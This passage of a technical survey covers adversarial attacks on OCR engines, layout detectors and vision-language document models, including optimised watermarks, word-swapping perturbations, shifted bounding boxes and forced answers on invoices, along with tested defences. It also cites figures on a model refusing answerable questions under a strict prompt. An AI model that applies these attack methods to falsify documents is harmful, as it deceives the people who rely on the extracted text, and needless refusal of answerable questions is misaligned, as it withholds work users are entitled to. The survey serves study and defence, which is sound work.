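| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 | 11.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55.8 | 35.8 | 29.6 | 3.3 |

Even with the best parser, the complete system scored 5 points lower than with the corrected transcription, a relative loss of 14 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL had the best scores overall and the lowest edit distance, but did badly on reading-order questions. On those questions, MinerU and Marker, which use separate models and explicit rules to order the text, scored almost as well as the corrected transcription. MinerU may have had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues used it to propose the paragraph pairs for most of these questions and then corrected about 20 per cent of the pairs by hand. All these parsers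 are at least a year old.

In another experiment, they distorted the page images with creases, shadows, blur and similar defects before parsing. At the highest noise level, the performance of most retrievers and language models fell by nearly half. Dense retrieval was no more robust than BM25, and among the answering tests, performance fell most on reading-order questions. Increasing the language model's size from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters helped only a little, giving correct answers despite parsing errors for an extra 3.5 per cent of the questions.

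In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 570 business documents with features such as multiple columns, extreme page shapes and tables that continue across pages. GPT-5 answered questions from the ten highest-ranked chunks. On multi-column documents, replacing a correct transcription with PaddleOCR-VL's output lowered the share of evidence retrieved by 19.6 points and answer accuracy by 32.0 points. Failed retrieval therefore seems to explain only part of the damage, and the rest probably arose when GPT-5 read the retrieved text. This is consistent with the spliced invoice example, in which the retriever finds the right words but the splicing has changed their meaning.

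PaddleOCR-VL's parsing score barely reflected this, at 84.4 on the multi-column documents and 86.9 on normal ones. Documents with ordinary watermarks had a lower mean parsing score of 80.5 across the tested parsers, but a mean answer accuracy of 90.2 per cent. A language model can often work out a few damaged letters from the surrounding words, as long as those words are in the right order. The comparison between document types isn't quite even, because Sun and colleagues gave the multi-column set extra questions designed to expose structural errors.

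The overall pattern held when Sun and colleagues replaced their dense retriever with BM25 or another dense model, and when a language model chose where to split the text into chunks. *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) also reports that missing or noisy transcription was a dominant cause of failure, and that better OCR improved both keyword and dense retrieval.

### Whether the answering model can compensate

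*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) tested how often the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B declines to answer when evidence is missing, which is the safest response. With an ordinary prompt, it declined only 45.5 per cent of the questions that couldn't be answered from the documents. An explicit instruction to decline when the evidence was insufficient raised this to 74.6 per cent, but the model then also refused 27.7 per cent of the answerable questions, up from 6.2 per cent. A user whose parser has dropped a clause may therefore get an invented answer, and a stricter prompt reduces that risk but causes more needless refusals.

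Another option is to give the model the page images as well as the text. In the same study, this narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst of three parsers from 15.7 to 4.2 points on documents created digitally. Results on scanned documents remained sensitive to the choice of parser. Using both sources also gave higher accuracy (52.5 per cent) than using parsed text (38.8) or images (45.6) alone.

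Sun and colleagues replaced the text with images instead of adding images to it, but still used the parsed text for retrieval. Average accuracy fell from 73.5 to 52.9 per cent, so they conclude that images don't remove the effect of parsing errors. Their figures also support a more favourable reading. Although GPT-5 was much less accurate overall when it answered from images, parsing errors lowered its accuracy by only 1.1 points compared with a correct transcription, against 16.2 points when it answered from text. Damaged text may therefore often be good enough to find the right page, even when it is too damaged to answer from.

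None of these tests used attacked pages, where the image also carries the attacker's changes. A thin mark that makes a parser skip a line might not mislead a model that reads the whole page, but an attacker could optimise the changes against that model instead. Han and colleagues attacked pages in this way, and on one of them Qwen2.5-VL answered "100,000,000 pounds" when the correct figure, still legible on the page, was 26,761.

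## Attacks that start elsewhere: character recognition, box coordinates and whole-page models

Instead of the layout stage, an attacker can target the recogniser, the box coordinates that OCR software passes to a later model, or a model that reads the whole page without separate stages. The damage from each differs from that of a wrong layout box.

### Changing one word at a time

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program. Tesseract analyses the page layout, cuts the text into images of single lines and passes each line to a neural network. Song and Shmatikov altered only the lines containing the words they wanted to change, put them back on the page and ran the complete program on the result.

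For each position along a line, the network outputs a probability for every character and for a blank. The software then removes repeats and blanks, so the sequence "p, a, a, blank, y" becomes "pay". The attacker chooses a false text $t'$ and minimises

$$c\,L_{\text{CTC}}\big(f(x+\delta),t'\big)+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the recogniser, and $L_{\text{CTC}}$ is small when the sequences that collapse to $t'$ have a high total probability. The second term keeps the change to the image small, and $c$ balances the two terms. This is a stricter goal than breaking a layout, because the output has to match one exact string.

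Song and Shmatikov tested 120 pairs of similar-looking antonyms, such as "ascend" and "descend", in 16 font styles. Depending on the font, Tesseract read the altered word as its antonym in 79 to 97 per cent of cases. They also altered an email so that Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21" and "5 minutes" as "50 minutes". In a statement about troops in Afghanistan, it read "increase" as "decrease". The rest of the text stayed intact and in order, so readers had little reason to doubt the output.

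They then passed Tesseract's output to text classifiers. They chose the false words by searching for replacements within two character edits of the original and keeping those that moved the classifier's score furthest. For long film reviews from IMDB, changing 1 to 2 per cent of the words was enough to push the classifier's confidence in the correct verdict below 0.01. Short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes needed changes to about 30 per cent of the words to push it below 0.1.

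On the altered images, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 100 to 0 per cent for IMDB and from 100 to 5 per cent for Rotten Tomatoes. These figures overstate the risk for an average review, because Song and Shmatikov used only reviews that the classifiers had judged correctly and for which the false text was already known to fool them. They still show that the image attack reliably delivered the false text to the classifiers. In a similar test with news posts on four topics, 86 per cent of the texts that Tesseract extracted were classified under the topic the attacker had chosen.

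The attack was also fragile. The altered images didn't fool OCRopus, another OCR program, because it turns every pixel black or white before reading, which erases most of the perturbation. An altered word couldn't be reused in another document, because the network's output for a word depends on the surrounding words. One example still worked after being printed and rescanned, but it needed about five times the usual perturbation, and Tesseract tends to reject images that noisy.

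### Hiding the change in a watermark

In *FAWA*, Chen and colleagues confined the changes to a grey watermark over the target word. They attacked Calamari-OCR, which also reads text as a sequence, and made it output the text they had chosen every time. On average, the watermark version needed 60 per cent less perturbation and 78 per cent fewer iterations than the same attack on a white background. In one example, they turned a favourable film review into a hostile one by changing words such as "funniest" to "scariest" and "best" to "worst", but they didn't run a classifier on the result.

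A change aimed at one letter has to be near that letter, but one aimed at a model's view of the page can sit elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues moved their watermark about 10 pixels to the right, so that it no longer covered the target letter, the success rate fell to between 36 and 45 per cent for four of the five fonts. It stayed at 83 per cent for Courier, whose thin strokes make it easy to attack. The attack also needed about 18 times as much perturbation. The watermark by Han and colleagues worked just as well on Qwen2.5-VL in the background as on top of the text.

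Even unoptimised watermarks cut Calamari-OCR's accuracy from 100 per cent to 7 per cent for Courier and to between 53 and 77 per cent for the other fonts. When Chen and colleagues optimised the watermark with the correct text as the target, accuracy returned to 100 per cent.

*Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020) describes a similar attack on a Chinese recogniser, tested on 158 pairs of original and target text. Some of the altered images also worked on Tesseract, although the attackers had no access to its internals. This shows that attacks can transfer between recognisers, but the evidence is limited.

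### Damaged lines on an otherwise readable page

More recently, Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, wanted to stop students from copying assignments into a chatbot. They tested EasyOCR, Tesseract and GOT-OCR2, a vision-language model made for reading documents. One of their methods, ADBA, needs only the text the software returns. It compares two candidate patterns of change at the same strength, keeps the one that alters the output, and repeats this, often thousands of times.

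They applied ADBA to selected lines of nine university assignments, then ran OCR once on the attacked lines alone and once on the whole document. The table gives the CER in per cent at maximum pixel changes of 8/255 and 64/255.

| Software | Attacked lines, 8/255 | Attacked lines, 64/255 | Whole document, 8/255 | Whole document, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 4.4 | 49.8 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| GOT-OCR2 | 19.8 | 57.9 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
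| Tesseract | 4.7 | 48.6 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

The smaller change is the baseline here because the clean results come from a different test, in which GOT-OCR2 did much worse. GOT-OCR2's high error on barely altered lines is probably unrelated to the attack. Salaun and colleagues attribute it to the missing page context, since the model is designed for full pages.

The stronger perturbation made about half the characters in the attacked lines wrong, but raised the error for the whole document by less than 2 points. If GOT-OCR2 misread the lines equally often in both tests, they would account for only 3 to 5 per cent of the text. If they make up more than that, it must have read them better as part of the page. It may have used the surrounding text to fill gaps, as Salaun and colleagues suggest, or the perturbation may have lost some of its effect when GOT-OCR2 processed a larger image.

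One wrong layout box can easily damage more text than an attack on character recognition. On a page with 40 lines of 75 characters, two attacked lines with a CER of 50 per cent add 75 errors, or 2.5 per cent of the page. If the layout detector misses a paragraph of eight lines, the output loses 600 characters, or 20 per cent of the page. An attacker who targets recognition has to alter every word or line they want to damage, while a layout error affects everything in the region at once.

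Unlike a missing paragraph, the garbled lines also show the reader where text is damaged. Song and Shmatikov's false words are harder to notice, but producing them requires control over the exact output, which ADBA doesn't give the attacker.

### How much garbled text a chatbot can repair

Salaun and colleagues also altered whole pages with diagonal stripes, wider spacing and letters of uneven opacity, without optimising these changes against any software. They gave the extracted text to ChatGPT and graded how well it completed each assignment. The error rate in the last two columns is the share of possible points that ChatGPT lost. All figures are percentages.

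| Software | CER, clean | CER, altered | ChatGPT error, clean | ChatGPT error, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 6.9 | 55.9 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7 | 48.1 | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| Tesseract | 2.3 | 100.0 | 5.6 | 100.0 |

ChatGPT earned 78 per cent of the points with EasyOCR's text, even though the CER was above 50 per cent, but none with Tesseract's text. Tesseract's CER was exactly 100 per cent, the score an empty output would get, so it may have failed to find the text rather than misread it.

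These results come from nine assignments, with one ChatGPT answer for each extracted text, so small differences between the programs mean little. The altered pages may also be hard for people to read, because the table's results are for stripes at 25 degrees. Salaun and colleagues interviewed four experts in typography, design and cognitive psychology, who all found vertical stripes readable and diagonal ones unreadable.

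### Moving the boxes after OCR

Some document models, such as LayoutLMv3, rely on OCR to read the text. LayoutLMv3 receives the extracted words, a box for each word or line, and the page image. It then labels the words, for example by marking which number on a receipt is the total. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, by Nguyen Tien and Le, tests what happens when an attacker changes these inputs.

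Box coordinates pose a technical problem for such an attack. The model rounds them to whole numbers and looks up a list of learned values, an embedding, for each one. A gradient can't pass through this lookup to show which way to move a box. Nguyen Tien and Le therefore trained a small additional network to estimate a box's centre, width and height from the model's embeddings. This network is differentiable, so it lets the attacker change the embeddings by gradient steps and convert the result back into boxes. The attacker maximises

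$$L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\big(1-\text{IoU}(\hat B,\tilde B)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the document model's error, $\hat B$ is the set of boxes estimated from the original embeddings and $\tilde B$ is the set estimated from the altered ones. The second term penalises boxes that move too far. The attack takes ten steps, pulls the boxes back whenever they break the limit, and keeps the permitted version with the largest error.

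In the main setting, each altered box must have an IoU of at least 0.6 with the original. If a box keeps its size and moves sideways by a fraction $s$ of its width, the IoU is $(1-s)/(1+s)$, so the limit allows a shift of up to a quarter of the width.

Nguyen Tien and Le tested six combinations of changes on scanned forms (FUNSD), receipts (CORD and SROIE) and document questions (DocVQA). The table shows how many points LayoutLMv3 lost when each box covered a line, with each pair giving the loss from random box shifts and then from optimised ones. The scores are F1 for the first three datasets and answer similarity for DocVQA, which has results only for random shifts.

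| What changes | FUNSD | CORD | SROIE | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 7.9 / 13.3 | 1.3 / 4.8 | 0.5 / 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Boxes and the pixels inside them | 16.2 / 13.2 | 3.1 / 5.0 | 0.3 / 6.3 | 0.0 |
| The same, plus blur, noise or similar damage | 17.8 / 14.4 | 3.1 / 5.2 | 0.4 / 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Text (10% of characters replaced) | 7.3 / – | 7.1 / – | 20.8 / – | 34.5 |
| Boxes and text | 16.6 / 22.8 | 11.7 / 11.8 | 23.0 / 26.1 | 35.8 |
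| Boxes, pixels and text | 28.9 / 29.2 | 13.2 / 18.4 | 23.4 / 28.2 | 35.4 |

Optimised shifts usually did more damage than random ones, but not on FUNSD when the pixels moved too. The difference was clearest when the shifts were tightly limited. With a minimum IoU of 0.9, random shifts lowered the FUNSD score by only 0.5 points, while optimised shifts lowered it by 6.5.

Results also depended heavily on the task. Moving the boxes hardly affected answers on DocVQA, but replacing a tenth of the characters lowered the score by 34.5 points. Question answering apparently depends much more on correct words than on exact positions. Position matters more in forms, where it partly determines which value belongs to which label.

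Line boxes were more vulnerable than word boxes. On FUNSD, optimised shifts of line boxes lowered performance by 13.3 points, compared with 1.3 for word boxes. Nguyen Tien and Le explain that a line box covers more words, so one wrong box gives all of them a false position. The limit on shifts probably adds to the effect because it is proportional to box width. A quarter of a word's width may be 25 pixels, while a quarter of a line's width may be 250, enough to move the line into a neighbouring field. When only the text changed, lines and words differed by only 0.1 points, which supports an explanation based on the boxes.

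The boxes, pixels and text optimised for LayoutLMv3 lowered other models' scores by widely varying amounts. On FUNSD, LayoutLMv2 lost 55.5 points and ERNIE-Layout lost 6.7. GPT-4.1 mini, which received text and boxes but no image, lost 3.4. Part of each loss comes from the replaced characters, so these figures don't measure sensitivity to boxes alone.

The attack moves boxes after OCR has already read the words, so it isn't an attack on a layout detector. It gives recognised words false positions and never merges, splits or deletes boxes, whereas a misplaced layout box affects which words reach the recogniser. The experiment also assumes that the attacker can edit the data between OCR and the document model. A sender who controls only the page would have to find an image change that causes the same shifts, which Nguyen Tien and Le didn't attempt.

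### Forcing an answer from a whole-page model

When a model answers questions directly from the page image, an attacker can target the final answer instead of the extracted text. *Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) does this with Pix2Struct and Donut, two small models without a separate OCR stage, using 1,000 invoices with five questions each. The attacker has full access to the model and knows the question in advance, as a supplier might if a company asks the model for the total on every invoice.

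Such a model generates its answer one token at a time and gives every possible token a score. For Pix2Struct, Pintore and colleagues used the ordinary training loss. That wasn't enough for Donut, so they minimised

$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_k z_t[k]-z_t[y_t]\Big)$$

where $T$ is the length of the false answer, $z_t[k]$ is the score of token $k$ at position $t$, and $y_t$ is the token the attacker wants there. A position adds nothing to the loss once the wanted token has the highest score, so the attack concentrates on tokens that are still wrong.

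One version of the attack could change every pixel on the page, by up to 8/255 for Pix2Struct and 32/255 for Donut. The other could change only a square in the bottom right corner, by up to 96/255. Each side of the square was 15 per cent of the length of the page's shorter side. On the example A4 page, the square measures 372 by 372 pixels and covers 1.6 per cent of the area. The table shows roughly how often the model returned exactly the chosen answer.

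| Model | Whole page | Corner square |
|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | Nearly 100% | Almost 100% |
| Donut | Just below 80% | Below 20% |

Pintore and colleagues saved the altered pages as image files, tested them on unmodified copies of the models, and found that the attack survived the models' own resizing. Answers to other questions about the same page mostly did not change, so a spot check with a different question would probably miss the manipulation.

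Controlling several answers at once was much harder. The attack's success rate on Donut was close to zero with only two questions, while on Pix2Struct it fell more gradually. Even when the attacker aimed only to make answers wrong, the attack didn't affect questions left out of the optimisation. By contrast, Han and colleagues' watermark made Qwen2.5-VL fail on nearly all the questions it had answered correctly, but it didn't let the attacker control what the model said instead.

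The attacks forced answers such as "No Answer" and "Try later". Pintore and colleagues say the method extends to any text, including a false amount, but they didn't test a false amount. The models they attacked are weak by current standards. On clean invoices, average answer similarity was only 51 per cent for Pix2Struct and 41 per cent for Donut, so the success rates may not apply to today's larger models.

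### Comparing the entry points

The attacks differ in how much of the document they damage and in how precisely the attacker can choose the result.

| Target | What the attacker needs | Demonstrated damage | Control over the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | The model itself, or thousands of queries | Chosen words or lines | Exact words with access to the model, garbling without it |
| Layout pass (WASP) | The model's image encoder | Most of the page's text | None demonstrated over particular regions |
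| Boxes after OCR | Access to the data between the two models | Wrong labels and answers | None demonstrated over particular fields |
| Whole-page model, known question | The model and the question | One answer | Exact answer |
| Whole-page model, any question (WASP) | The model's image encoder | Most answers | None |

A supplier who wants a higher payment would do best with an attack that gives exact control, because changing a single digit is enough and the rest of the invoice still looks normal. A layout attack suits a publisher who wants to block copying, because it can spoil a page without altering each line separately. However, no published layout attack has removed a single chosen clause.

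The success rates aren't comparable enough to rank the targets. Success might mean producing one exact word, one exact answer or any wrong answer, and the permitted pixel changes vary from 8/255 across a page to half the full range inside a watermark. The models also span about eight years. No experiment in this group applies the same limit to the same pages at each entry point.

### Whether removing the layout stage helps

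A whole-page model avoids the routing failure that Han and colleagues found in MinerU2.5, but it still has to locate the relevant text and determine its reading order from features that an attacker can disturb. The attacks on Pix2Struct, Donut, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 all succeeded without a layout stage, so removing that stage seems to move the weakness into the model.

If a whole-page model returns only an answer, an engineer has no boxes to inspect, and an answer forced by an attack can look like an ordinary mistake.

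Removing the layout stage may still help against attackers who can't get a copy of the model. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* describes a pilot attack on DeepSeek-OCR, which combines layout analysis and recognition in a single generative model. The attacker sees only the returned text. To estimate a gradient for each update, the method tries adding random patterns to the page and subtracting them from it, then compares how each change affects the similarity between the new text and the original.

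None of the pilot's nine completed test pages met the criterion for success, and the attackers couldn't make DeepSeek-OCR produce a text of their choice. On some demonstration pages, however, the model repeated text, stopped early or included parts of its own prompt in the output. Stopping early has the same effect as missing the last regions of a page, and repetition resembles the effect of duplicate boxes, although no separate detector is involved.

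That criterion was very strict, however. The similarity score, which is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts, had to fall to 0.05 or less. If the model returned only the first half of a page, with no misread characters, the score would be about 0.67, and the attack would count as a failure even though half the text was missing.

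## Defences, and how far they have been tested

A parser's operator can clean the image before layout detection, train the detector to resist adversarial changes, correct the boxes before recognition, or check the finished text. Any of these may work against an existing attack but fail against an adaptive one, meaning an attack designed to take the defence into account. Of the defences below, only resizing and image purification have clearly been tested against adaptive attacks.

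### Resizing the page

An adversarial pattern depends on exact pixel values, and shrinking a page blends neighbouring pixels. Han and colleagues tested whether shrinking pages makes their watermark, WASP, ineffective. They limited the longer side of 96 DocVQA pages to 1,280, 1,600 or 1,920 pixels and asked 403 questions about them.

They also tried an adaptive version that optimises one watermark for several page sizes at once by minimising a weighted sum of the losses. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

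| Model | Longer side | Plain watermark | WASP | Multi-scale WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Original | 4.2 | 97.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1,920 | 7.7 | 25.3 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1,600 | 6.1 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1,280 | 9.1 | 16.6 | 32.9 |
| InternVL2.5 | Original | 9.4 | 72.0 | 69.3 |
| InternVL2.5 | 1,920 | 10.5 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| InternVL2.5 | 1,600 | 10.4 | 62.9 | 66.5 |
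| InternVL2.5 | 1,280 | 10.8 | 48.9 | 63.9 |

On Qwen, resizing pages to the smallest size removed most of the attack's effect, while answer similarity on pages with a plain watermark fell only from 0.858 to 0.840. The multi-scale attack recovered 16 of the 81 points that the original attack had lost, but lost 12 points on pages at their original size. Han and colleagues added this test on Qwen after the main study, so it is better read as exploratory.

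Resizing helped InternVL much less, and the adaptive attack undid most of that benefit. The model's preprocessing may explain this. InternVL resamples every page into at most twelve tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, plus a thumbnail. A grid of three by four tiles measures 1,344 by 1,792 pixels, so limiting an A4 page to 1,920 pixels hardly changes the model's input.

The test didn't include a parser. MinerU2.5 already resizes every page to a fixed thumbnail for its layout pass, and the attacker optimises the watermark for that size. Resizing the page beforehand would change the thumbnail, but an attacker who knew about this step could include it in the optimisation.

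The swap experiment on MinerU2.5 suggests where to apply such a defence. When the boxes were right, crops from attacked pages were almost as readable as clean ones. An operator might therefore need to blur or resize only the thumbnail, though nobody seems to have tested this. The crops could still come from the original page at full resolution, which would keep small print legible.

Converting the page to pure black and white is another defence that takes little compute. It stopped Song and Shmatikov's attack on Tesseract from working on OCRopus. It looks less promising against a watermark whose strokes can take any value from 0.2 to 1 on white paper, because a threshold of 0.5 would turn the darker parts of the strokes solid black.

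### Rebuilding the image with an autoencoder

Purification replaces the suspect image with a reconstruction. *TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Because the autoencoder is trained only on clean images, it should reproduce what clean text has in common and lose the attacker's changes.

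An ordinary autoencoder learns only to make its output resemble its input. Kumar and colleagues add a second goal, that the codes should have the same overall arrangement as the images. For each batch of training images, they compute the distances between all pairs of images and between all pairs of codes. They then use persistent homology, a technique that links items at gradually increasing distances and records when groups join and loops appear or close. This picks out the distances that matter most to the arrangement. The training loss is

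$$L=L_{\text{rec}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\lVert A_X^{\pi_X}-A_Z^{\pi_X}\rVert^2+\lVert A_Z^{\pi_Z}-A_X^{\pi_Z}\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error, and $A_X$ and $A_Z$ hold the distances between images and between codes. The superscripts $\pi_X$ and $\pi_Z$ select the important distances among the images and among the codes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second goal.

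"Topology" here refers to how the images in a batch relate to one another, not to the regions of a page, and the loss doesn't detect merges or splits. Kumar and colleagues hope the method will also preserve the strokes and loops of letters, but the loss doesn't measure these directly.

In the full version, a second network adjusts the rebuilt image to suit the classifier that will read it. Kumar and colleagues tested this version on single handwritten digits (MNIST) and letters (EMNIST), using two adaptive attack techniques separately and together. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) substitutes a smooth approximation for any part of the defence that blocks gradients. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random changes to the image. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

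| Attack | Digits, no defence | Digits, defended | Letters, no defence | Letters, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 99.1 | 9.2 | 97.7 | 28.3 |
| EOT and BPDA | 99.7 | 36.6 | 98.7 | 44.3 |
| BPDA | 99.6 | 81.1 | 95.3 | 84.5 |

Kumar and colleagues take the low EOT figures as a sign that the defence does more than hide its gradients. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, so the defence should be judged on its BPDA figures. Oddly, adding EOT made BPDA much weaker, which may mean that the combined attack was poorly tuned.

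Some of the non-adaptive tests were very mild. The stronger projected gradient descent setting changed each pixel by at most 0.01, about a third of the 8/255 limit that Pintore and colleagues used for Pix2Struct. The undefended digit classifier still had an F1 score of 96.6 per cent under this attack, so there was little damage for a defence to repair.

The test closest to real documents used FAWA, the watermark attack on character recognition, against five recognisers reading computer-generated words. Purifying whole words didn't work, so Kumar and colleagues cut each word into characters, purified them one by one and reassembled the word. They left out the second network to keep the system lightweight.

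| Recogniser | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, defended | Character accuracy, no defence | Character accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 100.0 | 78.8 | 48.1 | 71.0 |
| Rosetta | 99.8 | 44.1 | 69.7 | 86.0 |
| STAR-Net | 98.9 | 65.2 | 74.5 | 79.8 |
| RARE | 99.9 | 87.7 | 51.3 | 65.2 |
| TRBA | 99.8 | 60.8 | 46.7 | 80.3 |

The defence recovered many characters, but FAWA still succeeded in 44 to 88 per cent of cases. Kumar and colleagues report results for adaptive attacks only on the single digits and letters, so a watermark optimised against the purifier might succeed more often.

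In its present form, the method also can't protect a layout detector. It purifies single characters, so they must be located first, and a layout attack does its damage before that point. A purifier for whole pages would have to preserve column gaps, table rules and small print while removing faint marks that may look much like them.

### Ordinary damage as a test of the detector

Chen's RoDLA benchmark from 2024, the standard robustness test for layout detectors, applies twelve kinds of damage to pages, each at three levels of severity: rotation, warping, perspective distortion, text watermarks, background images, uneven lighting, thickened ink, thinned ink, defocus, motion blur, speckles and paper fibres. None of these is an adversarial attack. The detectors in the original comparison were trained only on clean pages.

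Some kinds of damage are harder to cope with than others, so RoDLA compares each detector's errors with the errors one would expect. The resulting score, mean robustness degradation (mRD), is

$$\text{mRD}=\frac{100}{12}\sum_{p=1}^{12}\frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\frac{1-\text{mAP}_{s,p}}{E_{s,p}}$$

where $\text{mAP}_{s,p}$ is the detector's score under damage of type $p$ and severity $s$, and $E_{s,p}$ is the expected effect. Chen estimates this effect from two measures of how much the image has changed and from the errors of a baseline detector, Faster R-CNN. A lower mRD is better, and a value above 100 means that the detector does worse than expected.

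*DocLayout-YOLO* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most recent results, for a new version of the detector built on YOLOv12 and trained first on a million synthetic pages. The table shows mAP in per cent on PubLayNet-P, the benchmark's set of scientific articles, and the last column shows mRD. The first row is Chen's own detector, which is also called RoDLA.

| Detector | Clean | Rotation | Watermark | Motion blur | Paper fibres | Mean of all twelve | mRD |
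|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoDLA | 96.0 | 31.6 | 92.9 | 67.7 | 0.3 | 70.0 | 116.0 |
| YOLOv12-X | 96.9 | 29.4 | 95.9 | 72.9 | 13.2 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| DocLayout-YOLO-X | 97.5 | 21.2 | 97.4 | 76.3 | 95.9 | 85.8 | 48.7 |

mRD averages the ratios of a detector's error to the expected effect of each type of damage. Under rotation, DocLayout-YOLO's error is 78.8 per cent and the average expected effect is 58.3, a ratio of about 135 per cent. Under paper fibres, the error is 4.1 per cent and the expected effect is 40.6, a ratio of about 10 per cent. A detector with a good average can therefore still have a serious weakness. The new detector handles rotated pages worse than either of the others in the table.

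Zhao and colleagues' model beats YOLOv12 by 9.1 points on average, and 6.9 of those points come from better handling of one kind of damage, paper fibres. Training on synthetic pages may explain this, since Chen had already found that detectors pre-trained on documents coped better with fibres and speckles. However, Zhao and colleagues' robustness test doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of their changes to the network.

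The gain nearly disappears on M6Doc-P, which has more varied pages and 74 categories of region. The new detector averages 68.0 per cent on its damaged pages, against 67.7 for YOLOv12. The new detector's mRD is 118.8, so it still does worse than expected. Scores fall further when several kinds of damage are combined. Chen's detector scored 64.9 per cent on M6Doc-P pages with warping and a watermark, but 41.9 per cent when the pages also had uneven lighting, defocus and speckles.

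Even a perfect score on this benchmark wouldn't show that a detector can resist an attacker. Chen states that the benchmark measures average performance under each kind of damage, not performance in the worst case. If $a(x)$ is the detector's accuracy on page $x$, the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[a(o(x))\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{\delta\in\Delta}a(x+\delta)$$

where $o$ is a randomly drawn kind of damage and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Suppose there are 1,000 possible patterns of grey inside a watermark and only one of them breaks the detector. A random pattern is harmless 99.9 per cent of the time, but an attacker who finds the harmful one succeeds every time.

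Han and colleagues found that optimised changes to a watermark can do far more damage than random ones. Random changes inside the watermark's strokes made Qwen2.5-VL fail on 5.2 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly, while optimised changes of similar strength made it fail on 96.8 per cent. The gap between plain and optimised watermarks was similar for MinerU2.5. DocLayout-YOLO's loss of only 0.1 points to ordinary watermarks is no evidence that it would resist WASP.

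The new version may also have inherited a weakness. It builds on YOLOv12, and Zhao and colleagues exclude NMS from their speed measurements, which suggests the detector relies on it. If so, an attacker could try to exploit close scores between overlapping boxes, as described earlier. The paper's robustness tests cover only the twelve kinds of ordinary damage.

### Training on attacked pages

Adversarial training prepares a detector for the worst case more directly. At each training step, the software first searches for a harmful change to the page and then teaches the detector to give the right answer anyway:

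$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the detector's parameters, $y$ for the correct boxes and $\ell$ for the detection error. The inner search is itself an attack. If it takes ten gradient steps, each training step needs roughly eleven times the usual computation.

Naparstek and colleagues trained BusiNet this way in 2022, and their earlier example of its resistance to a mild perturbation is encouraging. But BusiNet finds words and characters, and doesn't group lines into paragraphs or identify where a column ends.

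No published layout detector seems to have been trained this way. Chen mentions a study by Fronteau, Paran and Shabou of adversarial attacks on document classifiers, but those models give a single label to a whole page and draw no boxes.

Training would also prepare a detector only for the kind of change it included. If $\epsilon$ limited the change to each pixel to 8/255 during training, the detector might still fail on a watermark whose strokes can change by 0.5, or on a thin black line. Its developers would have to include these cases in training, then check that accuracy on clean pages hadn't fallen.

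### Correcting the boxes before recognition

A defence can also act on the boxes before the parser crops anything. Liu and colleagues did this for DETR-type detectors by replacing NMS with a trained component that decides together which candidate boxes to keep and the order in which the parser reads them.

A component that has learned what a usable set of boxes looks like could help against a false merge. It might keep two column boxes that non-maximum suppression (NMS) would delete because a wide box scores slightly higher.

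A component that selects among the detector's proposed boxes can't recover a paragraph if the attack leaves no usable box for it. The selection also depends on the detector's output, which the attacker has already disturbed.

Liu and colleagues designed the method for dense pages with overlapping candidates and tested it on ordinary benchmark pages, so its effectiveness against adversarial attacks is unknown.

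### Asking another model to inspect the boxes

A vision-language model could check each page for errors after the layout boxes are drawn on it. The best model on the *LED* benchmark was 64 per cent accurate at this task, which is too low for screening a large archive. If 10 of 10,000 pages carried an attack, and the model were equally accurate on attacked and sound pages, it would flag about 6 of the attacked pages and about 3,600 sound ones. Someone would have to check more than a third of the archive and would still miss about four attacks.

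The comparison may underrate models released since mid-2025. The errors in *LED* are also often subtler than the effects of WASP. A simple rule that flags an empty layout on a page full of ink would catch the most extreme cases, such as the 37 attacked pages for which MinerU2.5 returned no boxes.

An operator could extend this rule by measuring how much ink lies outside all the boxes. WASP cut the share of true content inside the boxes by more than half, so the check should flag many attacked pages. It would also flag some pages with ordinary watermarks, whose strokes put ink outside the boxes too. It would miss a merge, since a box over two columns leaves no ink uncovered. The check is an inference from the published figures, and nobody appears to have tested it.

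### Comparing the output of two parsers

An operator can run two different parsers on each page and look for passages that appear in only one output. This requires no clean copy of the page and no knowledge of the attack. It works best if an attack designed to mislead one parser does not affect the other.

Some evidence supports this, although none of it comes from parsers. WASP transferred poorly between the Qwen and InternVL families but much better between some related models, so two parsers built on the same vision encoder would be a poor choice.

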